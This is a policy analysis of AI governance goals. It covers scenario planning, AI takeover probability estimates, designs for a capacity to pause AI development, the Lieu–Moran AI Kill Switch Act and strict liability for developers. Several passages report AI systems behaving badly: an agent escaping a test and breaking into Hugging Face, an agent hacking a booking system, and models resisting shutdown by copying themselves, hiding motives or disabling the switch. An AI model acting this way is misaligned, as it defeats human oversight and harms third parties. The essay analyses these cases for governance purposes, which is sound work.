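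CFG used a lot of judgement in deciding which futures to discard. It dropped those in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) cause no large-scale misuse, because it considered them possible but less useful to policymakers. That makes sense for contingency planning, but it means that controls on AI are tested mostly in futures where there is misuse to control. A policy that does well in all of CFG's futures might still be unnecessary in many of the futures it left out.

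CFG also treats an international agreement as part of the setting. One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have adopted a binding limit on AI development. An official in Brussels cannot decide that alone, so planning for either answer is reasonable. But an advocate of international inspection is trying to bring such an agreement about. Scores across these futures can show whether inspection technology would be useful once governments are negotiating, but they provide little evidence about whether campaigning for negotiations is worthwhile.

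For its policy study, CFG had evaluators score each option on its long list and pick ten favourites. It gave extra weight to options with many votes and to those the evaluators felt confident about. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside to an option in a particular future, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial.

The final list of twenty options includes verification through hardware tracking, secure computation and tamper-evident logs. CFG rates it as urgent, one level below its six most pressing options.

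The twenty include neither a capacity to pause AI development nor a strict liability rule. Their absence is weak evidence against them, since CFG's preference for tractable options could explain it. Europe also hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the power to halt training there would affect few of the systems that worry people most.

### Writing one future out in detail

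Scoring a policy can leave unclear when it would fail. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, suggest trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company has the incentives to act as the proposal requires. They think this exercise reveals problems in many proposals for handling advanced AI. Plans to "beat China", for example, usually don't specify what the winner should do during the year before China catches up.

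The exercise changed the policy priorities of its inventors at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. They were writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. They noticed that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme of verification research earlier in the story.

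This is a stronger argument than a high score because it concerns the order in which things have to happen. Governments can sign an agreement in months if they are frightened enough, but engineers may need years to build and test the equipment to enforce it. Advocates who wait for diplomacy to begin before asking for verification research could therefore be too late. The argument depends on a deal between the two countries being possible at some point. If it never is, the research loses much of its value, though the United States could still use some of the technology to trace smuggled chips.

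Strict liability does poorly in their scenario, in which an American company in 2027 uses an AI system to speed up its own research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system is aligned, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it loses the race if it shuts the system down. Liability might have prevented some reckless product releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company that expects either to win an enormous prize or to lose everything has little reason to fear one.

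Turner and Kokotajlo accept that this verdict on liability depends on the scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts would still function after the harm and could make the developer pay damages, which gives it a reason to be careful. Liability could also be a useful part of a larger package. They object mainly to people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability.

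A scenario-robust goal can fail in one scenario without being disqualified. Passing a scenario is also only weak support for a goal, as Turner and Kokotajlo say themselves. An author who chooses the events can make almost any policy succeed. Critics made a related complaint about the finished scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the two countries agree to a verified slowdown. One of these critics, Richard Ngo, had helped improve the scenario before publication. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo called its optimism selective and found it hard to tell which events were recommendations and which were included for realism.

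One part of a plan can hold up better than the whole. The blogger thezvi concedes that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the slowdown, since they would be giving up a lot to prevent something they do not think is coming. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors and chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the slowdown would still do good if governments carried it out only partly or badly. He thinks its core, verification and very strong transparency about research, "suffices to go pretty far".

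### Putting numbers on political will

Greenblatt has also estimated how much safer the world would be if governments took AI risk more seriously. Plan D, in which they take it least seriously, is roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures adopted. Plan A, in which they take it most seriously, is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt at first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, but later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent because 7 percent would require governments to carry out the plan almost perfectly. This reduced the estimated benefit of Plan A over Plan D from 38 percentage points to 26.

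Greenblatt's co-authors give very different figures. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a business consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D run from 10 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt). Under Plan A they are much closer together, from 70 to 81 percent. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, made a fuller comparison of what might happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029:

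| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance that the plan happens (five authors) |
|---|---|---|
| International slowdown with verification (Plan A) | 72% | 3–15% |
| American rules that slow developers for at least two months | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company slows down by itself for at least a month | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race at close to full speed (Plan D) | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than the others in the table. On these figures, domestic rules improve the odds by 20 points compared with racing, but by only 5 compared with a voluntary slowdown. An international agreement adds another 27 points. Someone who shares this view should value an American capacity to pause partly as a step towards a deal with China. A capacity to halt for two years instead of two months might be worth more by itself,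 but Lifland's row for domestic rules also includes much shorter slowdowns.

The figures in the first column apply only if somebody has already adopted the plan. The second column shows how unlikely the authors think the best plan is to be adopted. Neither shows how much a campaign could raise that chance.

If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk of a takeover would fall by 0.26 points on Greenblatt's revised figures and by at least 0.6 points on Kokotajlo's. These estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but nobody has a good way to tell in advance whether a campaign would move the odds by a full point or by a tenth of a point, which is a tenfold difference in benefit.

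These estimates come from five people who wrote a document together and share its premises. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Someone who shares Lee's view would put the risk under Plan D far below 45 percent, and would therefore see much less benefit in every other plan in the table. The co-authors' agreement that Plan A is best is therefore weaker evidence than if five people had reached that view separately.

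### The four contested goals under three plans

Specialists who disagree about these goals often favor different overall plans. Under cooperative development, governments regulate several competing developers, agree on common rules with other countries and help defensive technologies stay ahead of dangerous ones. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small group of allies takes close control of its leading AI projects and tries to build powerful AI first. Under a global moratorium, the major powers stop developing AI above some level of capability until they know how to make it safe.

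Which plan looks best depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment is. If powerful AI is more than twenty years away, cooperation has time to work even if alignment is difficult. If it is less than five years away and alignment is easy, racing becomes more attractive, because treaties are slow and the winner could probably control what it had built. If time is short and alignment is very hard, who wins hardly matters because nobody could control the result, and a moratorium looks like the only workable plan. The middle cases are the least clear, because an AI system might behave well in tests without being aligned, and ordinary regulation could miss the difference.

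The four contested goals fit these plans unevenly:

| | Cooperative development | Strategic advantage | Global moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware-enabled verification** | Checks that countries keep common rules | Helps keep chips away from rivals | Essential |
| **Pause readiness** | A fallback if safety research falls behind | Could stop one dangerous project, but a long halt gives up the lead | Essential |
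| **International inspection** | Makes agreements credible | Conflicts with the plan | Essential |
| **Strict liability** | Gives companies a reason to take care | Little effect on a project the state controls | Covers existing systems only |

Verification has the broadest support, with recommendations from CFG, Turner and Kokotajlo, and Greenblatt. These recommendations are not completely independent, because CFG sought informal feedback from the team behind the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. The table also omits a disagreement about who does the checking. A supporter of strategic advantage wants American officials to know where exported chips are, but does not want Chinese officials to check chips in Texas. Location checks on exports therefore hold up across all three plans, while mutual verification is valuable mainly to people who think a deal is possible.

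Pause readiness, the capacity to halt AI development, holds up better than an actual halt. A halt makes sense mainly if alignment is hard or time is very short, but the capacity for one is also useful under cooperative development, because governments could tighten their rules step by step if the evidence became alarming. Even a government determined to win the race might want to stop a training run that had gone wrong. But it would want to keep that power for itself, so a pause law written for a treaty might not suit it.

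The value of international inspection depends most on relations between states. If alignment is hard, governments have a strong reason to want inspections, but these would achieve little if the United States and China were each convinced that the other would cheat whatever the inspectors found. Advocates who put inspection first are therefore relying on diplomacy as well as on a view about AI.

Strict liability depends on a gradual future in which companies still fear courts and harms are small enough for somebody to pay for. A moratorium is hardest to justify in that same future. Strict liability and inspection each work in scenarios where the other is weak, so an advocate can reasonably support both, though this may look like confusion about what is coming. If advocates kept only the goals that score well under every plan, they would drop liability and lose protection in the kind of future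 that many sceptics of AI catastrophe consider most likely.

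## Design studies of the capacity to pause AI development

The comparisons so far have treated pause readiness as a single item, but a government would have to build it in parts, which differ greatly in difficulty and in how much opposition they provoke. Two 2025 papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examine those parts in detail. Its researchers report that some of the necessary technology does not yet exist, even though MIRI wants a halt and might be expected to play down the obstacles.

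### An option to halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the capacity an "Off Switch". It would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have several levels, so officials could stop one kind of activity for a few months without halting all frontier AI development.

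Building the capacity to pause AI development is a separate decision from using it. Barnett and Scher think a halt will be needed, but they accept that too few people agree, so for now they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open. They expect people who doubt their view of AI risk to want many of the same tools, which would also help governments deal with terrorists who misuse AI.

The design studies divide a halt into stages. Acute risk mitigation deals with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A short-term pause lasts months or years and allows time to negotiate and to build better controls. A long-term moratorium lasts years or decades. A government could prepare for the emergency without ever building the capacity for a pause or a moratorium.

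### What a halt would require

If a president decided to stop the training of all new frontier models, officials would need to know where the AI chips are. Chips are the obvious thing to control because frontier training takes very large numbers of them, they are easy to count, and only a few companies make them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres. They put chips that report their own location in their lowest category, for technology without a working prototype. Some chips would be hard to track under any scheme because their owners keep them among ordinary servers or inside military sites.

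Officials would then have to stop the chips or limit what they do. Shutting everything down would be easiest, but it could also stop ordinary work in the same data centre, such as a bank's fraud checks. To spare that work, inspectors would have to distinguish it from a training run. Barnett and colleagues consider controls at the data centre ready to use, including kill switches for chips, limits on the connections between machines, and outside measurements for guessing the type of work. They rate software monitoring as far from ready and easier to evade.

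A ban on training may not be enough to pause AI development. Barnett and colleagues distinguish limits on training from limits on post-training (later adjustments that can add abilities) and on inference (running a finished model). During a training ban, a company could keep improving its methods by using finished models to automate its research. A halt meant to slow automated research would therefore have to restrict inference too, which would affect ordinary customers.

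Controlling chips also becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same abilities from fewer of them, so a long halt might need bans on some lines of research. Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures on technological readiness alone. Of these, 15 face no technological hurdle, 12 need significant effort and 8 lack a prototype. The first group includes tracking key researchers, possibly even their location, which would probably meet more opposition than an unfinished chip design.

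The legal questions are less settled. Barnett and Scher ask whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, under which powers, and through what chain of command. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. This partly answers the question, since officials can evidently stop access to a released model using a law written for another purpose. But the order did not stop any training, and American companies' foreign subsidiaries could complicate an order to do so.

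Carrying out a halt order would also require inspectors who can read a data centre's records, evaluators who can test models, and officials who know whom to call at each company. Neither paper estimates how many people this would take. An agency could not recruit and train them in the week after a disaster, so staff may be the part of the capacity that most needs to be built in advance. Fewer legislators are also likely to object to a budget for inspectors than to a power to halt development.

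Those officials need a trigger, meaning evidence that would justify an order. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and other developers learn of the result and pause as well. An order based on a failed test is easier to defend in court than one based on general alarm. But Barnett and Scher point out that a halt ordered after a system becomes uncontrollable is too late, so the trigger has to come earlier. An earlier trigger produces more false alarms, and Barnett and Scher leave open how to balance the two risks.

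The rule for resuming is the least developed part. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that development can continue without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. They add that researchers do not yet know all the technical problems they would have to solve first. This standard provides no way to measure progress toward ending a pause. A narrower rule could let developers resume once they had fixed the fault behind a failed test, but it might miss dangers that no test covers.

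The papers therefore describe components of a pause capacity but not a complete design. Barnett and Scher say that Off Switch plans lack a concrete goal, and they rank a detailed design among their top research priorities. They also ask what a minimal version would look like and suggest one that works only inside the United States.

### Parts that are useful in an emergency

Several parts of a halt would also help a government deal with a single dangerous system.

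| Part | Readiness in 2025 | Use in a narrower emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment records and data-centre inspections | No technological hurdle | Help locate the machines running a rogue system |
| Controls at the data centre | No technological hurdle | Shut that system down |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Needs significant effort | Makes theft or escape harder |
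| A limit on computing power used in training | No technological hurdle to setting one | Little, because the dangerous model already exists |
| A ban on some algorithmic research | Needs significant effort | Almost none |
| Monitoring of consumer computers | No working prototype | Matters only if the system has spread to them |

Emergencies also require some tools that a planned halt does not. Barnett and colleagues suggest identity checks at cloud providers and online banks to make it harder for a rogue system to rent machines or move money. They also suggest circuit breakers to stop a failure from spreading through stock markets or power grids. Shutting down a system is fairly simple if it is confined to data centres, but Barnett and colleagues are unsure that anyone could stop one that has spread to personal computers. The measures they suggest researching for that case include switching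 off parts of the electrical grid.

The emergency measures are politically easier. Barnett and Scher, who regard the capacity for a sustained halt as the key to the whole proposal, say that many stakeholders support preparing for acute risks. An advocate could start with the emergency measures and hope to add the rest. But Congress might treat an emergency law as the solution, which would leave the more contested sustained halt with even less support.

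### The request from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatories later grew to 1,324, according to Willison.

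Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's statement that frontier development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the need for tools for pacing development. The post also cites Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with company sizes on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive.

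People with opposing views could sign the letter because it does not specify who would control the "tools" or what would trigger their use. One OpenAI signatory opposes stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause, while another thinks the world may urgently want an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger. A stronger letter would have been clearer, but it would almost certainly have had fewer signatures and perhaps no corporate endorsements.

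The letter is good evidence that employees at the companies a pause would restrain accept the case for preparing for one, but weaker evidence that the companies would support a particular bill. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond when asked about a bill introduced five days before the letter.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

That bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually.

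Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down entirely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
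- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident had occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the ability to cause harm would not by itself justify an order, but an incident would not have to be catastrophic to do so. Read literally, the bill would cover a system that pursued a trivial but unintended goal, although the order would have to be proportionate.

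The company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order and would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Inspectors could visit to check compliance.

Breaking the general rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that had only just reached the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days at the $20 million rate. For a much larger company, a year of defiance would cost at most $7.3 billion, which it might consider paying if it thought it was about to win a race for superintelligence. The bill also lets the Attorney General go to court to enforce an order.

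Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, it will expire in early January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, as chair of the House Democratic caucus in a chamber that Democrats control. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned in September to introduce his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that senators thought no AI bill was advancing.

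### Stopping one model and halting development

An order under the Lieu–Moran bill would apply to one company after an incident involving one of its systems. If Homeland Security made a developer shut down a coding agent that had begun hiding its actions, the developer could still train the agent's successor, and its competitors could still sell their own agents. The bill would not cover a company that was training a more powerful model but had not yet sold anything.

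The bill may not fully cover the event that prompted it, in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to others, whereas the breach began in a test with an unreleased model. But the agent had arguably left the controlled environment, and Roll Call reports that it also used a released model. Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding internal systems to the definition.

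Shutdown may also be harder than the bill assumes. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models can resist by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. If a company has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies others have downloaded.

To halt development, officials would have to stop every developer above some threshold, including those that had done nothing wrong, check that none had moved its work abroad, and maintain the halt after the original emergency was over. The bill sets no limit on training, creates no register of chips, and contains no test for when a system may be turned back on. It would, however, give one agency experience of receiving incident reports, inspecting AI companies and defending its orders in court, which are all part of being ready for a pause. The bill's sponsors include a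 Republican.

### Objections and replies

Many opponents fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) compares the risk to what happened with nuclear power. U.S. regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, even though the country did not ban new reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Rising costs and weak demand explain part of that gap, though strict rules contributed to the costs. A similar pattern in AI could delay new medicines and other benefits for a generation.

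This objection applies especially to MIRI's proposal, because its standard for resuming is so demanding, and much less to a law with an expiry clause. A permanent pause would also be harder to sustain for AI than for nuclear power. Barnett and Scher expect AI to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before it becomes too dangerous to continue, so companies and armed forces would press to restart. People who think alignment will take decades would see a long pause as a success, and an expiry clause can't settle that disagreement.

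Another objection is that chips would pile up during a pause. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts made in 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If developers stopped training for two years while factories kept producing chips, the first new model could use ten times the computing power of the last one. Developers would have had those chips by then anyway, but the pause would remove the intermediate models from which researchers might have learned before the largest one arrived.

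Governments could raise the limit on training in steps to avoid the jump. They could also halt production of the chips, as Barnett and colleagues propose in a separate plan. Only a few dozen advanced factories would have to close, rivals could easily verify the closures, and the pause might work without monitoring every data centre. This would avoid the jump at the end of the pause, but chipmakers would fight it from the start because they would immediately lose sales of their newest products.

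Rivals might also continue while the United States paused, the same problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described among the laboratories. Barnett and Scher reply that the right approach depends on the size of the American lead. With a large lead, the United States could pause at home and use the time to negotiate, and the sacrifice would show China that it was serious. With a small lead or none, both countries would have to stop together. A two-month lead would be gone before most negotiators had agreed on an agenda, so the capacity to pause only at home is much less useful when the race is close.

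Governments could abuse emergency powers. The Lieu–Moran bill would require Homeland Security to identify an incident, report to Congress and face a court, so Charles (2026) exaggerated in the column *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by presenting the bill as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". But the bill's definition of lost control is loose, and an administration that disliked a company could probably find an unintended goal in its product. A narrower definition would help, as would a rule that an order lapses unless a judge confirms it within days.

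The greater the power to pause AI development, the greater the risk of its misuse. Barnett and Scher want many countries to control an international off switch under a treaty that gives them all the same duties, partly so that no single government can misuse it. They still rate the risk that their favoured plan locks in a bad regime as middling, the same rating they give today's light regulation.

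The last objection is that readiness makes a pause more likely. Barnett and Scher would not deny this, since they want the switch because they expect to need it. Opponents are right about the effect, but a capacity that never changed what governments did would be worthless. Supporters reply that frightened officials will act whether or not they have good tools. The export order of June 2026 suggests what happens when they don't have them. It cut off every user of two models because Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign.

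Some supporters of the kill switch bill, such as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, expect developers with reliable controls to release products sooner. Beall compares the kill switch to the brakes that let a car go fast. If he is right, the narrow capacity could win over people who want faster AI, but it might also make developers overconfident about systems they cannot reliably stop.

### Scenarios in which the capacity fails

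Pause readiness is useless if dangerous AI no longer depends on large, visible collections of chips. This could happen if a developer published a sufficiently capable model, if better algorithms let a small group train one on ordinary hardware, or if other countries built their own chip industries beyond the reach of American controls. Barnett and Scher therefore ask what level of proliferation would make a halt impossible. Each of these changes becomes more likely with time, so a capacity built for 2027 might not work in 2035.

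The capacity to pause is also little use if the dangerous step happens inside a company without a warning that officials recognise, or if China is close behind and refuses to stop. In the second case, the United States could still shut down a rogue system of its own.

In a gradual scenario, officials responding to a false alarm could do harm by switching off a system that hospitals, banks or power companies depend on. This is why the Lieu–Moran bill would have Homeland Security consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. A pause could also be worse than none if only careful developers obeyed it and a reckless one took the lead. Barnett and Scher warn that hackers might break into the shutdown mechanism, or that a misaligned AI system might use it to shut off other AI activities.

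## Legal and economic analysis of strict liability for developers

A halt order requires an official to decide that AI development has become too dangerous, whereas liability law leaves that judgement to the developer and makes the developer pay if harm results. This approach appeals even to some opponents of regulation. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI czar David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products. Both prefer existing liability law to new rules. But existing law usually requires victims to prove carelessness, and the camps disagree mainly about whether to drop that requirement.

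### What a developer pays under each rule

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under a common American test, named after the judge Learned Hand, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If courts applied this test perfectly, developers would take every precaution worth its cost. But courts can only consider precautions that the victim's lawyers know about and can explain.

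Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that has a 5 percent chance of breaking into banks' systems and causing $1 billion in losses. Six more weeks of containment testing would cost $30 million and cut the chance to 1 percent. The testing would prevent $40 million in expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But no competitor does such testing, and the banks' lawyers have never heard of it, so a court would accept the company's ordinary precautions as reasonable.

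| | Company skips the test | Company runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the banks | $50 million | $10 million |
| Company's expected cost under negligence | $0 | $30 million |
| Company's expected cost under strict liability | $50 million | $40 million |

Under negligence, the company saves $30 million by skipping the test, whereas under strict liability it saves $10 million by running it, even if no court learns that the test exists.

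Strict liability also affects whether the company releases the agent at all. If the release would earn $35 million before these costs, a company facing strict liability would cancel the release, because its costs would be at least $40 million. Under negligence, the company would release the agent untested and keep the $35 million. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. Under negligence, victims bear any such harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

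Strict liability can lead a company to cancel a release that would benefit society. If customers gained another $20 million in benefits that the company could not charge for, the tested agent would be worth $15 million more than it cost, but the company would still cancel it. This is the best economic argument for the industry's claim that strict liability would slow innovation.

American law already applies strict liability to some activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category. A court could classify it that way without waiting for Congress. But according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute is still whether AI companies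 should be strictly liable or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Judges could object that AI is no longer uncommon, although few companies train frontier models.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example had assets of $600 million, a $1 billion accident would bankrupt it and leave the banks with $400 million in uncompensated losses. Its expected payment would be $30 million without the test and $6 million with it. The test would save it $24 million in expected payments but cost $30 million, so it would skip the test even under strict liability. It would need at least $750 million in assets for the test to pay for itself.

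The gap grows with the size of the accident. If the agent could cause $100 billion in losses, the test would prevent $4 billion in expected harm, but the company would still pay no more than $24 million for it.

The leading AI companies could pay far more than $600 million. But much of their value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, and those expectations would fall after a disaster, just as the claims arrived. Shareholders would lose their investment, and the victims and the public would bear the remaining losses.

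### Weil's proposal

Weil, now at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could feasibly compensate the victims. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the article, identifies two main faults in current law: it requires provable negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the three parts of Weil's proposal: strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

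Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would also award them after a smaller accident that reveals a risk of a much larger one. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe in advance, while there was still a court to collect the money:

*Punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of the smaller accident*

Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected losses are $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Ordinary compensation makes the developer face only the $1 million. To make it face the other $100 million, a court would have to award punitive damages of $10 billion whenever the accident happened.

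A jury would have trouble calculating the punitive award. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in a million, the award should be $1 billion, and expert witnesses could easily differ on the probability by that much or more. The punitive award in the example is also a hundred times the compensatory damages. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional, and even a new statute might not overcome that limit.

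A developer might not have $10 billion, so Weil would require it to buy insurance. In the example, a fair premium covering both compensation and punitive damages would be $101 million. An insurer facing a $10.1 billion bill would also have reason to ask for the containment test and to charge less if the developer ran it.

Developers might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Axios described an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A developer could prevent such lawsuits by keeping its agents away from booking sites, but the agents would be just as likely to break into other systems. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.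 This condition is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

### Objections to relying on the courts

A lawsuit can take years, while AI companies replace their models within months, so a 2030 judgment about an agent released in 2026 would come several generations too late to change that agent. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in a statement that courts may be slow to respond because they can rule only on the cases before them. A developer that expects to pay in 2030 still has a reason to be careful in 2026. But Eastland found few precedents on who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be, so a developer can't easily predict what it would owe. A statute could settle these questions before an accident.

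The policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. The containment test supports Weil's view, since a regulator could require the test only if it knew about it. But liability gives a company less reason to run the test if it would go bankrupt before paying full damages, whereas a regulator could order the test however few assets the company had.

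Under strict liability, victims need not show that the developer was careless, but they must also prove that its system caused the loss. A bank would have to find out which agent had entered its network, which model the agent used, and whether its user had told it to attack. The developer may hold most of that evidence. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, calls proof of negligence or a defect an impossible burden. Its model bill on strict liability for catastrophic harm would remove that burden, but victims would still need evidence of what the system did. Incident reporting, the consensus goal in the earlier example, would provide some of this evidence, so the two measures could be more useful together than separately.

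Insurers would struggle to price liability cover for AI developers. They have far less data on rogue AI agents than on car accidents, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that insurers would need new actuarial methods. It recommends strict liability for only some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. If Congress required cover that no insurer would sell, nobody could legally train the models concerned, which opponents of a pause would see as a halt that no official had ordered.

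Strict liability could be a heavy burden for small and open-source developers. A large laboratory can spread legal costs over millions of customers, but a university group that gives its model away cannot, and it has no way to monitor or recall the copies. Weil's insurance requirement would be light for models with few dangerous capabilities, but a small group that released a highly capable model would need as much cover as a large company. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes making whoever deploys an open model liable. That would protect the developer, but victims might get nothing if the deployer had no money.

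The final objection is that nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil accepts this, so the proposal relies on punitive damages after near misses. If a catastrophe comes without a near miss, there will be no earlier case in which a court could award those damages.

### The nuclear comparison

The United States has already tried combining liability with compulsory insurance in an industry whose worst accidents could cause damage exceeding any company's assets. When Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would provide only $60 million of coverage for a nuclear plant. The government added $500 million, and the law barred claims above the total.

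The operator of each nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's commercial reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, these make up to about $16 billion available to victims. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators can no longer defend themselves by showing they were careful, so liability becomes strict. The commission has never declared one, even after Three Mile Island.

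The nuclear industry's shared accident fund gives every plant operator a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for property insurance. AI laboratories could create something similar. If six laboratories each agreed to contribute up to $10 billion in the event of an accident, the fund could provide up to $60 billion. But they would have to let inspectors see some of their most valuable secrets, and an accident might frighten investors away from all six just when they had to pay into the fund.

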